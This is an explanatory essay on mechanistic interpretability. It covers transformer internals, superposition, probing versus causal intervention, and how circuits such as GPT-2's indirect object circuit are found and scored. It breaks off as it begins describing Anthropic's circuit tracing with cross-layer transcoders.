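# Circuits, causal models and conversation: three ways to explain what a neural network computes

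## What is there to explain in a neural network, and what counts as an explanation?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. What it does depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large language model has billions of them. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, and training then adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs on example data are good. No one writes down how the network should translate a sentence or add two numbers. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out how the trained network does these things.

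Circuits, causal models and interactive explanation are three ways to explain what a neural network computes. Researchers have tried them mostly on transformer language models, and all three presuppose some idea of what happens inside a transformer.

### One prompt through a transformer

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word here is one token, the prompt has five. A lookup table supplies a vector for each token, called its embedding, and from then on the model carries one running vector at each of the five positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back in, while the stream itself does no processing. The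 vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To determine how much the last position, "is", takes from "France", the head multiplies the query at "is" with the key at "France", number by number, and adds up the products. It does the same for the other positions, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at "is". Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head reads from and what information it moves are therefore separate questions.

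An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. The entries of the longer list are the block's neurons. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Paris" gets the highest score if the model answers correctly.

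That last vector is a sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $L$ is the number of layers, and the two terms in the bracket are what the attention heads and the MLP block of layer $k$ added. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Because everything adds up, one can ask what any single component contributed to the score for "Paris". The catch is that each term depends on the terms before it, so taking one out also changes the later ones.

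### Why the weights are not an explanation

It is easy to make up explanations for the France prompt from these parts, and the architecture allows at least two. An MLP block might retrieve the capital at the position of "France", and a head might then carry it to the end. Or a head could carry the country over first, with the retrieval happening later.

A neural network still needs explaining even though a researcher can read every weight and activation exactly, repeat any run and change any number halfway through. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this position to that of a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and can move each atom at will, but still has no theory of the weather. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point about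 mathematics. One could write out a language model as a single enormous formula, but it would be useless for explaining why the model answered as it did.

A good explanation, unlike the formula, is much shorter than the thing it explains and still lets a person work out what the thing will do. A zip file is also shorter than the document it compresses, but it doesn't help anyone understand the document. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore define understanding a network's decisions as knowing the mechanism well enough to predict the network's behaviour or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it. One of their examples is a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Where a person would add and carry, the transformer used a method built on Fourier transforms,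 which represent numbers by waves. Researchers had all the weights from the start but understood this only in retrospect.

### Features, and how a network can hold more of them than it has room for

An explanation needs units. Researchers have moved from neurons, the obvious candidate, to features, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A feature is a property of the input or of the planned output that the network represents, such as that the text is in French or that the next word should rhyme. Often a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The direction is a fixed vector, and multiplying it with the current activation (again entry by entry, then summing) measures how strongly the feature is present. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, warn that the literature uses "feature" both for the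 property and for the thing inside the network that carries it. Keeping to the first sense and calling the carrier a direction avoids much of the confusion. But not every feature has a direction. Barez and colleagues list several cases where the representation is not linear, and they regard the idea of features as directions as an approximation that holds in some settings.

The leading explanation for why neurons respond to unrelated things is superposition, in which the network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all five features were always active, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented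 all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

Arithmetic shows why this can work. If each direction has length one and an active feature has strength one, neighbouring directions overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and non-neighbouring ones by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. We can then recover the features by taking the dot product of the stored pair of numbers with each of the five directions, subtracting 0.31, and setting any negative result to zero.

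| Features active | Raw readings for features 1 to 5 | After subtracting 0.31 and zeroing negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1.00, 1.00, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the interference disappears completely, but the reading is somewhat too low. When features 1 and 3 are both active, the readout misses both and wrongly shows feature 2 as active. But if each feature is active on one input in ten, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 8% of inputs, and some of those combinations do no harm. Features that are rarely active can therefore be packed together with few errors.

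Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work showing that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, so finding such neurons doesn't prove superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network designed to undo the packing. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each nonzero entry. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many entries active at once. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a given entry and guess which feature it stands for. The rebuilt vector is inexact, and the error can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which a dictionary of 16 million directions, inserted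 into OpenAI's GPT-4, left it predicting text about as well as a model with a tenth of its training compute.

### Information that is present and information that the network uses

To find a direction in a network's activations that separates true statements from false ones, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, and does clearly better than it would with randomly assigned labels, the activations contain information about the property. But the network may not use that information. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but that is no reason to think the pond represents the word. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models of sentences can likewise encode linguistic properties that their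 task doesn't require.

To find out whether a network uses some information, one has to change it and watch what happens. Here interpretability borrows from the philosopher James Woodward, for whom X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Amnesic probing does this by subtraction. If $w$ is the probe's direction and $h$ the activation, the researcher replaces $h$ with

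$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

which removes whatever part of $h$ lies along $w$, and lets the run continue. Activation patching instead replaces an activation with the one from a run on another input: if an activation saved from the France prompt makes the model answer "Paris" to "The capital of Germany is", then it carried information that the model uses.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows how far the two kinds of evidence can diverge. It tested a true/false probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, broke the probe's direction down into the features of a sparse autoencoder, and ranked those features both by how closely they matched the probe and by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, while ablating the same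 number of features that ranked high only for matching the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. So most of the features that a naive reading of the probe would have picked out had little effect on what the model said. The gap also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) decoded a concept's broader category in all four models it examined, but in Qwen3 14B the directions that held this information only weakly controlled the model's predictions.

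Interventions can also mislead. If the output stays the same after an ablation, the network may hold the same information elsewhere. If the output changes, the ablation may have damaged a neighbouring feature along with the intended one, which superposition makes rather likely. A positive result is still much stronger evidence than a successful probe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a demanding test for whether an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the network get the property wrong, as with the Germany prompt that produces "Paris".

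### Three questions to put to a network

Someone who asks why the model answered "Paris" may have any of several things in mind.

Researchers may want to know which parts of a network produced its output. The answer is then a circuit, a small part of the network's computational graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. Or they may want to know which algorithm the network followed. They then propose a candidate algorithm, such as "identify the country, then look up its capital", and test for causal abstraction, which holds when matching interventions on the candidate and the network have matching effects. A circuit could be entirely correct without revealing the algorithm, since a diagram of twenty attention heads doesn't show what they jointly compute.

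Interactive explanation starts from what a person can come to understand by asking questions. The person asks an AI system a question, gets an answer, notices what is still unclear and asks again, and each side adjusts to the other. The understanding they reach depends on what they already knew and which questions they thought to ask.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations that meet four conditions. The explanation must concern the network itself, not the software around it (model-level). It must refer to things that really exist in the network, not convenient fictions (ontic). It must give an unbroken chain of causes from input to output (causal-mechanistic), and evidence must be able to prove it wrong (falsifiable). Circuits and causal models are meant to meet all four. A conversation meets them only to the extent that its statements can be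 traced back to the network's internals, and a fluent answer can easily fail this test. But the purpose of a conversation is for a particular person to understand the explanation, which none of the four conditions requires.

### Standards that pull against each other

Faithfulness is the standard researchers invoke most, and it has more than one meaning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. Completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for, and on how many of the relevant inputs. Intelligibility is whether people can follow the explanation. To measure how well an explanation helps people predict new cases, Barez and colleagues propose asking them to guess what the model will do on inputs they haven't seen, with and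 without the explanation, and taking the difference in accuracy.

An explanation can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. The full list of weights is complete, but nobody can follow it. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour. Adding components would raise that figure but make the diagram harder to read. The same trade-off applies to sparse autoencoders, where a large enough dictionary could give every data point its own entry, which would eliminate the reconstruction error but explain nothing.

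An explanation can also predict a network's outputs without being faithful to how the network computes them. For example, "It adds the numbers and wraps round" correctly predicts every answer of a transformer that has mastered clock arithmetic. This explanation is behaviourally faithful and easy to grasp, though it omits the Fourier method the transformer uses. That may be enough for someone who only needs the answers, but it would not help someone who wanted to know what will happen if they delete a component.

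The most worrying conflict is between faithfulness and intelligibility, because it is easy to miss. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers often focus more on showing that people find an explanation clear and informative than on checking whether it matches the mechanism. This rewards explanations for being persuasive. A clear but false account is worse than a muddled one because readers have less reason to doubt it.

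Philosophers of science would add that the right balance depends on what the explanation is for. A guarantee about a safety-critical system needs far more precision than a crude attempt to steer a chatbot. Williams and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and that we should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why, but they also hold that a trained network contains a definite explanation of its own behaviour, so there is something fixed for our explanations to be faithful to. These views can be combined, because the purpose of a description can determine how coarse it should be but not whether it is true. For example, "This head carries the name of the country to the last position" is a coarse description,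 but an intervention can still show it to be false.

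## How is a circuit found, and how much of the computation does it capture?

To find a circuit, researchers pick a behaviour, write prompts that bring it out, and then change the network's activations piece by piece to see which changes disturb the behaviour. The pieces that matter go into the circuit. Some choices in this process look minor but strongly influence which circuit they find.

### Computational graphs and patching

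A computational graph has a node for each step of a computation and an edge wherever one step uses the result of another. For a transformer, the nodes are usually the attention heads and MLP blocks, plus the input and the final scores. Because they are all connected through the residual stream, each node has an edge to nearly every node after it. OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019), the model circuit researchers have studied most, has only 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. The paper looks for circuits that contain one or two per cent of these edges.

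Each pair of prompts consists of a clean prompt, which brings out the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is very similar but calls for a different answer. To study subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet", after which the model should favour "are", with "The key on the cabinet", after which it should favour "is". They also need a metric, and here they use the total probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs.

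With such a pair, activation patching can measure how much one component contributes to the difference. The researcher saves the component's output from the corrupted run, puts it into the clean run, and lets the rest of that run continue. If the component outputs $n(x)$ on the clean prompt $x$ and $n(x')$ on the corrupted prompt $x'$, its effect on the metric $L$ is

$$c(n) = L\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - L(x)$$

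The corrupted prompt determines which part of the model's work the experiment can detect. A head that carries the number of the subject will have a large effect, but a head that deals with English word order won't, however much the model depends on it, because its output is about the same on both prompts.

Patching a head also changes whatever later components compute from it, so a large effect doesn't show whether the head acts on the output directly or through another head. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching, which can distinguish these cases. It sends the corrupted activation only to a chosen receiver, such as the final scores or the query of one later head, and keeps the other heads in between at their clean values.

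Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they run the model on the clean prompt with every edge outside the circuit carrying its corrupted value. Let $m$ be the metric for this mixed run, and let $b$ and $b'$ be the metric for the whole model on the clean and the corrupted prompt. Normalised faithfulness is then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

Suppose plural verbs lead by 0.6 after "The keys on the cabinet" and trail by 0.5 after "The key on the cabinet", and the circuit gives them a lead of 0.38 on the first prompt. Its faithfulness is (0.38 + 0.5) / (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.8, so it recovers 80% of the difference between the two prompts. Dividing 0.38 by 0.6 would give 63%, so the score depends on which formula a paper uses. The score can also fall below 0, or exceed 1 if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does.

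A high score is evidence that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. To test whether it is also necessary, researchers ablate the circuit, leave the rest of the network running, and check whether the behaviour breaks down.

### The indirect object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from Wang and colleagues, who found it by hand in GPT-2 small. Their prompts resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, and the gap between the two scores, the logit difference, averaged 3.56. A simple algorithm would solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

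Wang and colleagues made their corrupted prompts by replacing the names in the same sentences with three unrelated names. They used path patching to work backwards from the output, first finding the heads that act directly on the final scores, then the earlier heads that influence those heads' queries, and so on. They found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

| Class | Where it acts | What it does |
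|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write down its position |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and supply the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | The last word, "to" | Attend to the second "John" and alter the name movers' queries so that they avoid "John" |
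| Name mover heads | The last word, "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | The last word, "to" | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | The last word, "to" | Copy the name if the name movers are out of action |

The evidence for these roles varies in strength. To check that the three name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads rely more on the position of the first "John" than on the name itself. Changing the position signal from the duplicate token and induction heads did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, whereas changing the name but keeping its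 position did less than 8%. The negative name movers are less well understood, but Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the penalty for confident mistakes in training.

With every head outside the circuit ablated, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. This figure is a plain ratio, without the corrupted baseline used in the normalised formula. It doesn't mean that the circuit's 26 heads do 87% of the computation, because the ablation left other parts of the model's computation intact. Each ablated head's output was replaced with its average over sentences with the same template and unrelated names. This preserves whatever the head contributes to grammar or to the expectation that a name comes next. All the MLP blocks also kept running. Removing any single MLP block other than the first did little harm, but removing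 all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. The circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, but not the rest of the computation that this choice depends on.

Even within the attention heads, a faithful circuit can leave things out. Imagine a model with two identical circuits working in parallel, either of which would be enough. One of them alone would be perfectly faithful and would still omit half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore define completeness by comparing the circuit $C$ with the model $M$ after removing the same set of heads $K$ from both. With $F$ as the average logit difference, the incompleteness score is

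$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

and it should be small for every possible $K$. The circuit did well when they chose $K$ at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they searched for sets that made the gap as wide as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. (That this equals the faithfulness figure is a coincidence.) They couldn't make much sense of these sets, which mixed heads from several classes.

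Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers in a similar way. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. This is called self-repair. They suggest that it comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns to work without them, but they didn't test this. Self-repair can make ablation misleading. A 5% drop would normally suggest that the removed heads hardly matter, but these were the heads that contribute most to the answer. Backups are also easy to miss, because some of them do little until the main heads are removed.

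The circuit helped to predict a failure. If the model picks the name that isn't repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from under 1%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, slightly lower than without the extra sentence. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

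### Automating the search

Finding the indirect object circuit took experts a lot of work. The main automatic methods replace the patching experiments with a systematic search, and they differ mostly in how they estimate the importance of an edge or component.

| Method | How it estimates importance | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) | Removes each edge in turn and measures the damage | One forward pass per edge, so over 30,000 in GPT-2 small |
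| EAP (edge attribution patching) | Multiplies the change in activation by the slope of the metric on the clean prompt | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) | Multiplies the change in activation by the average slope at several points between the two prompts | About five times EAP, with the usual five points |
| RelP (relevance patching) | Multiplies the change in activation by a coefficient from a modified backward pass | Two forward passes and one backward pass |

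*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, an algorithm that starts with the whole graph and works from the output back towards the input. At each node, ACDC tests the incoming edges one at a time. It gives the edge its corrupted value and measures how far the predictions have moved from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold, ACDC deletes the edge permanently. On the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

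The method is less reliable than that result suggests. Conmy and colleagues report that how well it works depends heavily on the metric, the threshold and the corrupted prompts. It also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. On the indirect object task, it recovered the negative name movers only at very small thresholds, because removing them hardly hurts the metric and may even improve it.

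EAP avoids the thousands of separate runs by using calculus. A backward pass, the same operation that training uses, yields the slope of the metric with respect to every activation at once. For an edge from $u$ to $v$ with clean activation $z_u$ and corrupted activation $z'_u$, the estimated effect of patching is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the slope with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. This would be exact if the metric responded to the change in a straight line. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that it often doesn't. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects of patching and were about twice as large on average. EAP nevertheless matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did, averaged over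 three tasks. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

A straight-line estimate does worst where the slope happens to be flat at the starting point. Take a single activation and let $t$ run from 0, its clean value, to 1, its corrupted value. Suppose the loss stays at 0 until $t = 0.5$ and then climbs steadily to 0.5 at $t = 1$. Real patching finds an effect of 0.5. EAP uses only the slope at $t = 0$ and finds none. EAP-IG would average the slopes at $t$ = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and arrive at 0.4. (The actual method blends the token embeddings of the two prompts and lets the activations follow.)

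Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP block too low, and little else works without that edge. EAP-IG kept it. On the indirect object task, though, both methods levelled off at a normalised faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from actual patching scores soon passed 0.8.

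Slopes become noisy in deep networks, so *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, using rules meant to keep the total the same. In practice, it is a backward pass that treats some quantities as constants, such as the attention weights and the scaling factor in layer normalisation. On 100 indirect object prompts in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching for MLP outputs was 0.956 with RelP and 0.006 with ordinary slopes.

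All four methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train one policy to prune circuits for twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small, then applied it to seven others without further training. For one of these, completing "The capital of France is", the policy returned a circuit of 753 edges with a faithfulness of 0.84. On this scale, based on KL divergence, 1 means that the circuit's predictions match the model's exactly and 0 means that they are no better than with every edge cut. Running a new search for each behaviour still gives smaller circuits with less computation.

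As *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out, these methods don't assign a meaning to the nodes they select, so people still have to interpret them. For the France prompt, we can't tell from the 753 edges alone whether the model looks up the capital before or after it moves the country to the last position.

### Why one circuit can have many scores

The 87% for the indirect object circuit comes from one way of switching off the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeats the test with other settings that researchers regularly use. Replacing each activation with one from a single corrupted prompt, rather than with an average, lowered the score. So did ablating at every token position instead of only at those the circuit specifies. Ablating edges instead of whole heads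 raised it, and doing so only at the circuit's specified positions raised the median to well above 100%. This last result is worrying because the test matches how Wang and colleagues describe their circuit, in terms of edges and positions.

Miller and colleagues explain part of this with tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One of these transformers outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are the letter x. It has an edge that carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input of a given length. If researchers replace the edge's activation with one from another input, nothing changes, and the edge seems unnecessary. If they set it to zero, they destroy the position information and the model fails. Conmy and colleagues had used zero ablation to define the correct circuit but searched for it with activations from other inputs, so their methods appeared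 to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, three search methods all recovered it perfectly.

The choice of ablation is therefore part of the definition of the task. Someone who wants the indirect object circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all should use zero ablation, and someone who only wants to know how the model picks between names should use mean ablation. This is a reasonable answer to the disagreement between methods, and it doesn't imply that circuits are arbitrary. It does mean that a faithfulness score is close to meaningless without a description of the ablation.

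A score computed from averages hides variation between prompts, which I would expect a good explanation to keep small. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5, both average 2.25. The circuit therefore scores 100%, although its logit difference is 25% too low on the first prompt and three times the model's on the second. Averaging the two percentages instead would give 188%. Miller and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in the real circuit. Many prompts had scores far from the average, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of per cent.

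### Are circuits specific to their tasks?

A circuit made of parts that every task needs could be both necessary and sufficient for a particular task and still explain little about it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore tested two further properties. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific if removing it hurts performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit would.

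They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of nodes by EAP-IG or RelP score as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of nodes that appeared in at least half of these per-example circuits. They measured consistency by reuse, the share of a per-example circuit that the task circuit covers. To measure specificity, they set the task circuit's activations to zero, recorded the drop in accuracy on 200 new examples, and subtracted the average drop from zeroing the other five tasks' circuits. They did this twice, once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the nodes and once with individual MLP neurons.

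| Units and method | Median reuse across examples | Specificity gap, in points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are very consistent from example to example, but with EAP-IG, removing one task's circuit has nearly the same effect as removing another's. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur across examples. Li and Subramani found the same when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros, which is reassuring given the results on ablation.

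The two methods also select different components for a circuit. Li and Subramani measured overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. If every circuit had 20 components, these figures would correspond to about 7 and 14 shared components.

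Much of this seems to be due to MLP blocks, which made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. Each model has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks. The top 10% is 23 components, so a circuit made almost entirely of MLP blocks contains most of the MLP blocks in the model, and setting them to zero would presumably ruin performance on any task. RelP selects more attention heads, which helps explain both its low overlap with EAP-IG and its slightly higher specificity. But its component circuits were also much less necessary. Compared with ablating a random set of the same size and type, ablating them removed an extra 11% of the original accuracy on average, against 56% for EAP-IG.

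This objection doesn't directly apply to the indirect object circuit, because Wang and colleagues included only attention heads and left the MLP blocks intact. But it applies to a common way of validating circuits. Khadka, for example, checked specificity by comparing each circuit with a random set of edges of the same size, and the random edges turned out to be useless for the behaviour. A circuit made of general-purpose parts could easily pass that test. Comparing it with the circuit for a different task would be a much harder test.

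One reply is that whole MLP blocks are too coarse, because two tasks can use a block that holds many features in superposition for entirely different purposes. The neuron results support this, but the more specific neuron circuits were also less consistent. Li and Subramani then tried the features of a sparse autoencoder in Gemma 2 2B, hoping for units that would be both specific and consistent. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Finer units alone haven't solved the problem so far, though this test covered only one model, and graphs that trace features on one prompt don't require the same features to recur.

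Another possibility is that the tasks share components but connect them differently. Li and Subramani compared sets of nodes. Hanna and colleagues also compared edges, and found that circuits for unrelated tasks in GPT-2 small often had an edge overlap of only 0.05 to 0.15, even though their node overlap was at least 0.25. When they ran one task's circuit on another task, its faithfulness was close to zero for most pairs. These results fit a model that uses the same parts for everything but routes information between them differently for each task. If so, a list of components would leave out the routing, which is what makes the circuit interesting. I think this is plausible, but the two studies used different models and different tests, so settling it would take a direct comparison.

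The overlap may also be a genuine property of the models. Li and Subramani point out that training could favour general-purpose parts, which might help a model generalise. In Llama 3.2 3B, they found 17 components in the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. A circuit can correctly include these parts, but it is then a poor guide to where one could intervene on a single behaviour without affecting others.

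### One dataset, several mechanisms

Neurons might recur so rarely because the model uses different mechanisms for different examples of the same task. The usual methods can't detect this, because they average scores across all examples before selecting edges. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when two tasks are deliberately mixed in one dataset. The tasks were addition and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and must name the contents of one box.

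In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition had a normalised faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The circuit for entity binding scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks, with no more edges than the others, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. It shared 15% of its edges only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the entity-binding circuit and 28% with both. Someone who didn't know about the mixture might well look for a single algorithm behind this small, faithful circuit.

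The same thing can happen within a task. Rai and colleagues created variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and checked whether the circuit for one variant was still faithful on another. Across three models, the circuits transferred in both directions in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. In 86 pairs only one circuit transferred, and in 7 neither did. Even a seemingly trivial change could greatly reduce faithfulness. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task, but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

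One-way transfer is ambiguous, because one variant may need only part of the other's mechanism. The seven pairs without transfer are stronger evidence for separate mechanisms, and they occurred only in the indirect object and entity-binding tasks. The circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transferred in every case. Researchers therefore have to test how far a circuit generalises for each task, because a circuit that is faithful on one sentence template may not be the circuit for the whole task.

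Rai and colleagues propose finding several circuits per task. They give each example a profile of the edges that EAP-IG scores highly, group examples with similar profiles, and find a separate circuit for each group. On mixtures of different tasks, every group contained examples from just one task, although the method had no access to the labels. On the seven pairs of variants without transfer, the method mostly put the two variants in separate groups, and in four of the pairs the resulting circuits also clearly specialised in one variant or the other. Random groups produced circuits this specialised in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, grouping by profile was not consistently better than grouping at random.

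The method also inherits the weaknesses of the scores it uses to form the groups, which are considerable given how little EAP-IG and RelP agree. For variants within a task, Rai and colleagues had to set the number of groups to the number of variants they had created, which nobody would know for an ordinary dataset. Finding several circuits for a task also doesn't prove that the model uses several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which quite different circuits could each support the same behaviour, so they treat their groups as hypotheses. The most radical way to avoid mixing mechanisms is to stop averaging over examples and find a circuit for each prompt, which other researchers have begun to do for the indirect object task.

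## How does circuit tracing follow a single prompt through a model?

Circuit tracing finds a separate circuit for each prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the current form of the method at the AI company Anthropic and described it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They first build a modified copy of the model in which the direct effects of features on each other and on the output are easy to calculate. They then draw an attribution graph of these effects, using the features active on the prompt as nodes instead of attention heads or MLP blocks.

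### Building a replacement model

MLP blocks are the main obstacle to tracing a prompt. A sparse autoencoder can list the features present before and after a block, but the nonlinear step in between makes it hard to tell which earlier feature led to which later one. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the block. It predicts the block's output from its input using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits in GPT-2 small, including the one for prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15".

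Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations and the predicted MLP output are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\big), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

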